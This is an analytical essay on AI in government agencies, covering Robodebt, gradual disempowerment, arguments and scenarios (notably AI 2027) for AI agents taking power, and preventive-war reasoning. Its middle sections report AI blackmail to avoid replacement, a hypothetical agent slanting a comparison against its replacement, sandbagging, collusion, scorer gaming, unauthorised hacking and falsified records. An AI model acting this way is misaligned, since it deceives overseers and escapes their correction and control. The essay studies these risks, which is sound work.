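At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected the idea that agencies should always keep a human in the loop. He said the department no longer had the staff or contract support to do so (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to employees.

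Rojas would give an agent only minimal access, and would let it run without human involvement only where the agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and monitored the tools continuously. He also called for national rules on AI.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed. He said that the "human has always to be in the loop" and that his agency was taking this approach (MeriTalk, 2026). He compared careless use of AI to handing a child a gun, where the adult is responsible for what happens.

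Phogat is right that somebody has to remain responsible, but requiring a person to approve everything doesn't provide the 104 people who would do the checking. If an agency keeps the rule but loses the staff, officials will sign off on decisions without checking them, as in Niu's account. Without the rule, it would at least be clear that nobody had checked.

Rojas's conditions also have a gap. Limited access stops an agent from deleting a database or reading files it doesn't need, but not from wrongly refusing a claim if refusing claims is part of its job.

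### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a government can keep using a bad automated system. From 2015 the welfare agency, Centrelink, used software to compare the annual income in tax office records with the income that people on benefits had reported every two weeks. Staff had previously looked into mismatches themselves, often by asking the employer. Under Robodebt, if a person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

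For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. To clear herself, she would have to find old payslips, perhaps from an employer that had closed.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

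Niu argues that the software insulated the cabinet from the effects of its policy. In Niu's account, the software treated debts as correct until people proved otherwise, and made them so hard to dispute that ministers could continue the policy long after complaints would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy. The claim that debts were presumed correct fits what happened to the people who received them, many of whom paid money they didn't owe.

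The second part fits less well, because the warnings did reach the government. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had questioned whether averaging was legal in 2014, before the scheme began. By early 2017 the national press was reporting many complaints, and that year a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against some of the debts, but the tribunal didn't publish those rulings. The department didn't appeal them, and an appeal would have risked a binding judgment. The government relied on averaging alone until November 2019, when a test case was before the Federal Court.

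Robodebt was a simple rule-based system that ministers and officials chose to keep. They could have switched it off on any day of the four years it ran, so it isn't evidence that a machine held power. Robodebt does provide evidence that automation can weaken accountability, because it let the agency make debt claims on a scale that its staff could never have investigated, and it left each person to dispute the claim alone.

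A modern AI system might have made the fault harder to find. Once lawyers understood the averaging formula, they could show that every debt based on it had the same flaw. A language model could write a different, plausible explanation for each of 433,000 debts, and lawyers would have to work out what the explanations had in common.

### Why governments serve people

Australia's courts, elections and free press eventually ended Robodebt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what keeps such institutions working. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less. It involves no single seizure of power and doesn't require an AI system that seeks power for itself.

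The argument about governments starts from the fact that states depend on people. They need workers to run the economy and pay taxes, soldiers and police to keep them secure, and citizens who obey most laws without force. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

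AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems do most of the work, the state can collect its revenue from the companies that run them. Automated police and soldiers could replace people who might refuse an order. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complex for people to use without another AI system to explain them. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring the public.

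Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Because these governments don't depend on taxes, their citizens have less leverage. Rulers can also use the money to keep the army and other important supporters loyal.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who supply little labour but do vote. These examples suggest that voting can protect people who have little economic power. But pensioners today live among workers and taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has tested whether voting would still protect people if almost nobody's work were needed.

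### How the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area, the loss can spread to others. If the economy stopped needing people, the state might not protect them, and voters might not be able to restrain the state.

Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and use the extra profits for lobbying and advertising to win rules that favour further automation. People who no longer earn wages can't strike and have less money for unions, parties or newspapers. They may also get more of their news, advice and even friendship from AI systems, which could make it harder for them to agree on what is happening and organise against it.

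The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, makes citizens dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A government that pays most people's living costs gains economic leverage over its voters. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the remedy works only if the state keeps acting in the public's interest.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of the argument. Even without wages, some people would own capital, and they could have AI invest the income for them. This is a good objection to the idea that all human influence would disappear, but it is less comforting for the majority, because the essay predicts that only a small fraction of people would own such assets. The state would still depend on some people, but the result might be rule by a few owners.

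Competition makes it hard to reverse the handover of decisions to AI. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government may fear that slower human decisions will leave it behind its rivals in defence, economic planning or diplomacy. If a few countries limit their use of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries where citizens have the least influence could end up with the most powerful economies.

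People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace. If few young people train as claims officers because the work seems to have no future, an agency that wants people to make the decisions again ten years later will struggle to find trained staff. Each step can be sensible for the person or agency that takes it, so there may be no obvious moment to object.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, though they think people can still intervene. They explain why the pressures would all push in the same direction better than they show how strong those pressures would be. They do not estimate how much human work AI would have to replace before governments began to change.

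### Can people correct course?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI doesn't have to make responsibility disappear. They say that when nobody is accountable for a decision, it is because people designed the system or the institution that way. They set three conditions for using AI in an agency: named people must stay accountable, the staff who use a system must be able to verify that it works, and the system must not interfere with carrying out the law or keeping the state stable.

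AI designed this way could make an agency more open than it is now. A human officer who skims a file leaves no record of the pages she skipped. In the veteran's case, the system could keep a list of the passages it left out and their rankings. An auditor could then search thousands of files for medics' notes that ranked just too low to be included.

The second condition requires staff with the time and knowledge to check the system, and Rojas says his department can't afford them. Replacing officials with AI could also remove the variety of moral views that helps a civil service resist extreme policies, as Schmitz and Bryson concede, and good records wouldn't make up for the loss of officials who object.

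Another reply is that gradual change leaves time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or influence tend to organise, and political conflict changes how a technology spreads, but in their account society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

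He is probably right that people would resist, but they may not resist in time, and the conflict may not end well. Public pressure and the courts took four years to end Robodebt, even though its formula was crude and victims could prove it wrong with payslips.

The early signs of disempowerment may also look like good news. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads and collapse only shortly before AI can do all the work. People would then have little reason to object during the period when they had the most power to do so.

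### Evidence of a real loss of control

An agency can use AI heavily without its officials losing control, just as it can use electricity heavily. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in forming policy and in the courts. These would show growing dependence, but evidence of lost control would have to come from attempts to overrule or replace the systems. An agency could run some of these attempts as tests.

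| Test | Sign that officials are still in control | Sign that they have lost control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put known errors into a sample of AI drafts | Officials find most of them | Officials sign most of them |
| Order a lawful change in how the agency decides cases | Decisions change, and auditors can confirm it | Decisions stay the same, or nobody can tell |
| Turn the system off in one office for two weeks | Work slows, but staff can decide cases | Staff can't decide cases without it |
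| Reverse a decision that harmed many people | The agency finds and repays them within months | The agency can't work out whom it harmed or why |

Officials who fail the first test have become poor reviewers, but their agency might still be able to retrain them. Failing the second would be much more serious, because the people with legal authority would have tried to use it without effect. Officials resisted or misread orders long before AI, so an investigator would also need to show that the AI system, not the staff around it, was the reason nothing changed.

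Evidence about a whole country would have to cover many years. It would be a bad sign if governments got a growing share of their revenue from AI companies and also began to ignore large majorities of voters without losing office. Governments ignore voters for other reasons too, so researchers would need to compare countries that automated at different speeds.

US civilian offices dropped Claude quickly in early 2026, but that doesn't settle the third test. They could turn to other companies' models, so nobody learned whether they could have gone back to doing the work with people alone.

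## Could AI agents use their positions in government to take power?

People could lose influence over their government even if no AI system sought power. Many AI safety researchers also worry about misaligned agents that would deliberately use their access to take control. Unlike a secret loyalty, such aims could develop by accident during training, and the developer might believe the system was safe and sell it to a government.

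### Five premises

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Some AI agents acquire aims that their developers did not intend.
2. Power helps with most aims, so a capable agent with such an aim has a reason to seek it.
3. Posts in government give agents data, login credentials, legal authority and the trust of officials.
4. Many agents, often copies of one model, can coordinate with one another.
5. People notice too late, or they notice and cannot do without the agents.

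*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by forecasters and AI researchers, suggests how an AI model could develop unintended aims. A developer rewards the model mostly for completing difficult tasks and partly for being honest, but can check its honesty only on some questions. On the rest, a convincing false answer earns as much reward as a true one. After enough training, the model may pursue success at its tasks and treat honesty as a constraint to work around.

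Suppose a claims agent has ended up with the aim of closing as many claims as possible, and its agency plans to replace it with a rival developer's model. The agent can't close claims once it is replaced, so when it drafts the comparison for the purchasing office, it leaves out the other model's best test results. An agent could do this without being hostile to people or wanting to rule them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that power can be useful to an AI system in this way, but say it doesn't follow that every capable system will seek it.

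The first two premises depend on how developers train their models, so moving a model from a laboratory to a ministry doesn't make them more or less true. Embedding AI agents in government strengthens the other three premises by giving the agents access directly, putting copies of one model in many connected offices, and making the agents hard to remove once staff have left. A misaligned system could also try to gain power by hacking or by taking control of the company that built it, so keeping AI out of government would reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

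Legal authority can make an AI agent's misconduct harder to detect than a hacker's. A payment ordered by a hacker is unauthorised and somebody may investigate it, whereas an agent that a government agency has authorised to make payments can misuse that authority in ways that look like ordinary work.

Some agencies may already be giving agents more access than they can supervise. At a Washington-area conference on 2 December 2026, Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate described three gaps in how organisations deploy agents: the agents lack their own identities, staff can see little of what they do, and nobody can quickly disable one that goes wrong. Gary Barlet of Illumio said agents could be "the most dangerous insider threat you're ever going to face", MeriTalk reported. Both companies sell security products, and Appgate is developing an automatic kill switch, so they have a commercial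 reason to sound alarmed. But an agent that works under an official's login is hard to tell apart from the official.

The argument needs all five premises, which makes its conclusion less likely than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance. So people who find every premise fairly plausible can still disagree about the risk by a factor of ten.

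### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* illustrates the argument with a dated, fictional scenario. A US company, OpenBrain, automates most of its own research during 2027, while a Chinese company, DeepCent, follows close behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, called "race", the AI takes power.

The scenario's endings diverge in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as though it had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

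If two of the six had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have stopped using it, and in the scenario's other ending people stay in control. The race ending therefore depends on the warning signs remaining ambiguous and on fear of a rival outweighing them.

**Advising leaders (December 2027).** Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5, and most of them use it for hours a day. Within months it knows everything important happening in the government. It slants its advice and trades favours between politicians, and it breaks rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. It doesn't attempt a coup, because people could probably still switch it off.

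This step doesn't require superhuman persuasion. "AI 2027" says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. But the step does require that officials can't tell slightly slanted advice from good advice. That seems plausible for a question with no clear answer, such as how a rival will react to a new sanction. It is less plausible where several advisers with different interests examine the same advice, but in the scenario one AI advises nearly everyone.

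**Entering the military (2028).** Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and offers to design better ones within months. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of military decisions. In Beijing, DeepCent's AI makes the same argument. Both governments waive regulations in special zones where AI directs factory construction, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month.

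The commanders' decision depends on the fact that they cannot independently check the threat Agent-5 describes. An intelligence service that kept its own human sources and analysts might find that the danger was exaggerated. The robot production depends on a separate, very uncertain assumption about how fast AI could expand industry. Without the robots, Agent-5 would still need people to run power stations and repair data centres, however much influence it had in Washington.

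In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to stop their arms build-up. Their AI systems propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which they say will want both countries to flourish. Inspectors watch the United States replace Agent-5. But Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two misaligned systems, which had already agreed to support each other against people, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

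For this to work, two systems with different aims must be able to trust each other more than either government can trust its own system. They must also be able to design a successor that keeps their bargain. "AI 2027" suggests that an AI able to make a successor serve its own aims could also make one serve a compromise. Inspectors must be unable to tell what Consensus-1 will do, even though they can confirm that a data centre is running it.

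In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 handles much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity, before any minister talks to Agent-5. Government posts matter later, because only a government can suspend regulations, deploy weapons or sign the treaty that removes the last rival.

### How the scenario compares with reality

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In August the group put the figure at 70–90%. It said that at 75%, AI would be able to take over the work of a company's software engineers by mid-2027.

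These figures cover things like coding ability, revenue and computing power. They show that the authors predicted the pace of AI progress fairly well, but they offer little evidence about whether AI will develop hidden aims. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, was asked how they had decided that the AI would be misaligned. He said it was probably "the median view of our team going in". He also said that he was confused about how likely developers are to avoid misalignment, and that the team had no forecast of it comparable to its forecasts of capability.

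Events have also differed from the scenario in ways that affect the steps above. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its AI research into one national project from mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project says has not yet happened. The leading US companies were within two months of one another by early 2026, whereas the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. OpenBrain also stays close to the government, while the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, one of those leading companies, as a security risk.

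A closer race could make a takeover harder, because several companies' models could check one another. But AXRP's guest also expects companies that distrust their competitors to take more risks, and thinks a government with a favourite supplier might let that company crush the rest. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. In such a world, some systems might be misaligned and others not, and a government would have to work out which to believe.

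### What agents have done so far

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, tested whether 16 AI models from several developers would harm the organisation they worked for. Each model worked at a fictional company, where it could read and send email. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. No one had told the models to protect themselves, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

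The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. So the percentages don't predict how often an agent in an ordinary office would do this. Claude blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, but 7% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, a government's own trials could make an agent look safer than it is.

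A much larger, unplanned incident happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

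About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and some gained access to its servers. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check their records for cheating, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

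The agents took on different roles. One handed out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Others risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to the *Brief independent investigation*.

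The investigators found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified accounts of their own actions, all in small trials. The agents that explained themselves were trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no sign that they were trying to deceive people. Whatever the motive, falsified records would cause the same problem for an agency that relied on them to audit its agents.

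METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some cases, which could explain why the attackers accepted one another's instructions so readily.

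An OpenAI agent also got into a government system in June 2026, when it opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies before the Hugging Face attack.

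### From a test score to a ministry

The July incident is good evidence for the fourth premise, since hundreds of agents divided up work that nobody had approved. It also gives some support to the second. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they looked for passwords and wider access because those would help. If managers in a benefits office judge an agent by how many cases it closes, it might tamper with the case records for similar reasons.

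None of this shows that the agents wanted to govern. A passing score is a narrow aim that an agent can achieve within days, after which it would have no further use for Hugging Face's servers. Taking over a government would require aims that last for months or years and extend well beyond the task at hand. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

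The agents' plans did outlast individual agents, though. The agent that set up the main message board shared its research with a newcomer that became its successor, and some agents arranged for information to reach the group after their runs had ended. If an agency shuts down one misbehaving agent, others might therefore continue its work.

The agents also did not gain lasting control of any institution. Most of the attack's coordinators stopped when their runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI then deactivated the research model. An agent that opens files on a Medicare portal breaches security but gains no power over who receives care.

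The evidence on whether people notice in time is mixed. People stopped the attack, but OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. An AI company has more staff who understand agents than almost any government department. But OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, which a benefits agency would have no reason to do.

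### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known case against this kind of scenario in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people give it. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and that they test it in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. On this view, a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail in a minor role and never reach a position from which it could take over a government.

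They also argue that safety doesn't depend on giving AI the right aims. Banks and power stations limit what each employee can do, keep records and require a second person's approval, and organisations can apply the same controls to AI agents. For example, an agent's aims matter much less if it can't order a payment above $500.

The usual reply is that a misaligned system that is waiting to act could have the same good record as a safe one. Agent-5 wins authority in the scenario because it does excellent work, and the Army's cyber command plans to give its agents more freedom as they prove themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they consider this an engineering problem that developers can work on. They may be right, but agencies have to decide how much authority to give their agents before anyone has solved that problem.

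The argument that slow adoption limits this risk is stronger for some parts of government than for others. Pentagon staff adopted agents quickly, but mostly to write drafts. Agencies have been more cautious about uses where AI could do the most damage, such as controlling weapons or large payments. That caution might not last through a war or a severe staff shortage.

July's events also weaken the argument that access limits would stop AI agents from taking power, because OpenAI meant to isolate its agents and failed. But the failure had a specific cause that engineers can fix, a shared software store that nobody had designed to keep the agents apart. Sceptics can reasonably expect organisations to learn from such incidents, as airlines learn from crashes. People who fear a takeover reply that this only works if somebody can still fix the problem after every failure, and that a capable system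 would avoid visible failures until it was likely to succeed.

That reply makes the theory difficult to test, because good behaviour is then not evidence either way. Researchers could still find evidence for one side by training agents on long tasks in many different ways and checking whether any seek access that the task doesn't require. If agents did so only when a task was impossible, as many did in July, the danger would look much narrower than if they did so routinely.

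Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path to a takeover. An agency can hand many decisions to AI and still have the right to overrule it and a replacement to switch to, and courts may still be able to change the arrangement. A takeover requires all of these safeguards to fail and not be restored.

### Could a human coup open the way to an AI takeover?

A leader who used AI to seize power would have to give it access to weapons, communications and government records, and the authority to act without the usual approvals. That is much of what an AI would need to take power for itself. The leader would also have trouble finding people to supervise the AI, because most of those qualified would oppose the coup. If the AI had aims of its own, the leader would already have removed nearly everyone who might have stopped it.

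On the other hand, if the AI carries out the coup and then obeys its new ruler, that suggests it had no hidden aims, since it passed up an excellent chance to keep power for itself. A coup might also end competition between domestic companies, which would remove one reason for them to neglect safety.

An AI's obedience after a coup is less reassuring if a misaligned system would probably obey too. Suppose there was a 20% chance before the coup that the AI was misaligned, and that an obedient system would always hand over power. If a misaligned system would seize power immediately half the time and otherwise hand it over and wait, a handover lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to about 11%. If a misaligned system would wait 90% of the time, a handover lowers the chance only to about 18%.

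A misaligned system might have good reason to wait before taking power openly, because it could still need a human ruler to sign treaties, reassure foreign governments and keep citizens cooperating. The ruler would appear to be in charge, and might believe he was, until he gave an order that conflicted with the system's aims.

Competition with other countries would also continue after the coup. A ruler who feared a foreign rival would have a reason to keep giving AI more military authority, and fewer people would be in a position to advise against it.

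## Why might one state's adoption of AI lead a rival to attack?

A government that sees a rival state hand more and more work to AI may not know how much stronger the rival will become. Usually it will copy the rival, spy on it or wait. Some researchers in international relations worry that it might attack instead. There are four main ways this could happen:

1. A state expects AI to make its rival much stronger for good, and attacks while it still has a fair chance of winning.
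2. Both states are afraid of falling behind, so they put AI to work before testing it properly, and one of them mistakes an accident for an attack.
3. A state relies on AI so heavily that a rival could cripple it by breaking into the systems or shutting them down, which makes an attack more tempting.
4. A small group uses AI to seize the strongest state and threatens other countries, which may strike before the group is ready.

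### Building advanced AI and putting it to use

Most of the literature is about the race to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) or *superintelligence*, and much less is about the use of AI in government agencies. AGI is AI that can do a broad range of important work at least as well as people, while superintelligence would far surpass them. RAND (2026), a US research organisation that works on defence policy, distinguishes the race to develop AGI from the races to gain military power from AI and to adopt it across the economy.

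Arguments about a lasting shift in power mostly concern the development of AI. A government could fear a data centre where its rival is training a new model, long before any ministry uses that model. The danger from depending on AI comes almost entirely from using it, because nobody can cripple a government by disabling AI it doesn't rely on. Haste can affect both development and use. A group that wanted to seize a state would need AI that was very capable and was used in the armed forces or ministries.

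Adoption is usually slower than invention, which gives rivals time to respond. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND assumes that economies, armed forces and national leaders would need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrived. The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar point in the same collection. An AI system might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to learn to use the drones.

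Slow adoption could also let the country that finishes second in development come out ahead. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, copy their results and then use the technology better. If so, attacking American laboratories would undermine China's plan.

### Fearon's commitment problem

In 1995 Fearon explained why two states may fight even though both know a deal would leave them better off. One of his explanations is the *commitment problem*. A deal that suits both sides today can fail because one of them will have a reason to break it later and cannot bind itself to keep it.

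A *preventive attack* is an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Suppose countries A and B both claim a strait worth 1. A would have a 0.5 probability of winning a war today, but only 0.2 once B's armed forces have adopted AI. Each side's losses from fighting would be 0.1, whoever wins.

- If A attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
- If A waits, B will have an 80% chance of winning and could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war. B will therefore reject any settlement that gives it less than 0.7, which leaves A with at most 0.3.

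Since 0.4 is more than 0.3, A does better by attacking. Yet each country can expect only 0.4 from fighting now, so both would prefer to split the strait equally and permanently. B would promise this to avoid an attack. But once B is stronger, it could demand a larger share, and A would have to accept. A can foresee this, so it has little reason to trust the promise, even if B's present leaders mean to keep it.

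More generally, A does better by attacking when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. In this example, the fall is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. This rule assumes that B will later offer the most it would give up to avoid fighting. If A expects B to offer less, a smaller fall could be enough.

By this rule, ordinary office AI gives a rival no reason to attack. If B's new software made its army slightly better organised and cut A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.45, the fall would be only a quarter of the combined cost of war. But AI could also lower that cost. If robots replaced many soldiers and each side's cost fell to 0.02, a fall of just over 0.04 in A's chance of winning would be enough to give A a reason to attack.

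The speed of the change matters too. If B grows stronger over twenty years, it can offer A concessions each year worth more than the advantage A loses by waiting. B has little time to make such offers if its strength jumps within a few months.

B could solve the problem if it could bind itself, for example by accepting limits on its military AI that A could check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that this is hard because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector would therefore have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Embedding makes the two even harder to separate, because if the same agents plan deliveries for hospitals and for the army, B can't easily show that it has given up the military use.

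### Uncertainty about the shift

A's leaders won't know how far their chance of winning will fall, or whether it will fall at all. The table shows how the example changes with different numbers, keeping A's chance of winning today at 0.5.

| What A expects if it waits | Cost of war to each side | A's value from attacking now | The most A can get later | Does attack pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
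| Its chance falls to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| A 50% risk of falling to 0.2, otherwise no change | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | No |
| An 80% risk of falling to 0.2, otherwise no change | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Its chance falls to 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Its chance falls to zero | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |

If the losses from war are as first assumed, A does better by attacking only if it thinks the fall it fears is more than two-thirds likely. Doubt about AI therefore makes an attack less attractive to a leader who weighs the odds calmly, but it may not reassure one who cares most about avoiding the worst case.

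The calculation depends on what A believes about B's AI, and A may be wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. If B's government boasted to its voters that AI would soon make its armed forces unbeatable, A's leaders might believe it and attack.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that could push a state to attack a rival preventively. They consider both states that want to deny a rival the benefits of AGI and states that want to secure those benefits for themselves. A country with a temporary lead could also be tempted to attack, because its chance of winning will fall when others catch up. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work poses an awkward choice about whether to explain to leaders how powerful AI may become, since doing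 so could make an attack more likely.

Faster technological change would leave less time to find out whether a fear was justified. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century's progress squeezed into ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb would then have come around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Intelligence services that took years to assess a foreign weapons programme would have had to do it in months.

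Mueller himself doesn't think war is the likely result. In July 2025 he and three colleagues published an article, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". He also points out that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI that a private American laboratory had built. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic would give them some reason to doubt this.

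### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons greatly raise the cost of war. In the last two rows of the table, war costs each side 0.3, and A shouldn't attack even if it expects to lose all chance of winning later, because its chance can fall by at most 0.5 while the combined cost is 0.6.

Fearon's commitment problem supplies the argument for attack, but he also gives one of the best reasons to think that AI wouldn't lead nuclear powers to attack. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even AGI would be unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even with only 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the plan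 would succeed only about 37% of the time.

The defender could make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If a perfect missile shield ever became possible, the defender could smuggle weapons into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though it has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States.

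If Fearon is right, a rival's AI would reduce a nuclear-armed country's security much less than the example suggests. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally don't have this protection. Nuclear powers may also fight over places that neither would risk its cities for. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

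Leaders could also start a war because they misjudge their own safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another of the essays, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

Nuclear weapons are also less effective at preventing small attacks, such as a cyberattack on a data centre. Suppose sabotage would save A from a loss of 0.3, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10, or ten times the value of the strait. If the sabotage itself took almost no resources, its expected benefit would outweigh the expected loss as long as the risk of nuclear war was below 3%. A leader who put the risk at 1% would go ahead, despite having little evidence to distinguish 1% from 5%.

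### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's *mutual assured destruction*, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

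The argument starts from the fact that AI projects are easy to damage. States can already hack into them, and have a reason to if a rival tries to build superintelligence and dominate everyone else. A government that expects sabotage would gain nothing by trying, so it wouldn't try.

In the example, A would threaten to wreck B's AI project if B tried to pull ahead. B can expect 0.4 from a war today and about 0.5 from leaving things as they are, so it should hold back if it thinks the threat could lead to war. A's threat would then restrain B even though B's promise could not. But this works only if A can see whether B has held back, both states know what would trigger an attack, and the attack wouldn't start a larger war.

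Brundage's essay gives reasons to doubt that A could see enough. Governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has, because few companies make advanced chips. But a company may control a data centre in another country, and better algorithms can get more out of the same chips. Brundage thinks external signs alone are unlikely to show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work.

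It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch in the Cold War was a clear event, but an AI project improves in small steps, and governments have not agreed which step would count as a bid for dominance. A may attack a harmless project, or wait until B already has what A feared. Brundage thinks threats are safer when they enforce well-defined safety standards, and he says pre-emptive strikes become a danger partly because such standards don't exist. It would be even harder to set a threshold for government use of AI, because A would have to decide which of B's thousands of software purchases justified an attack.

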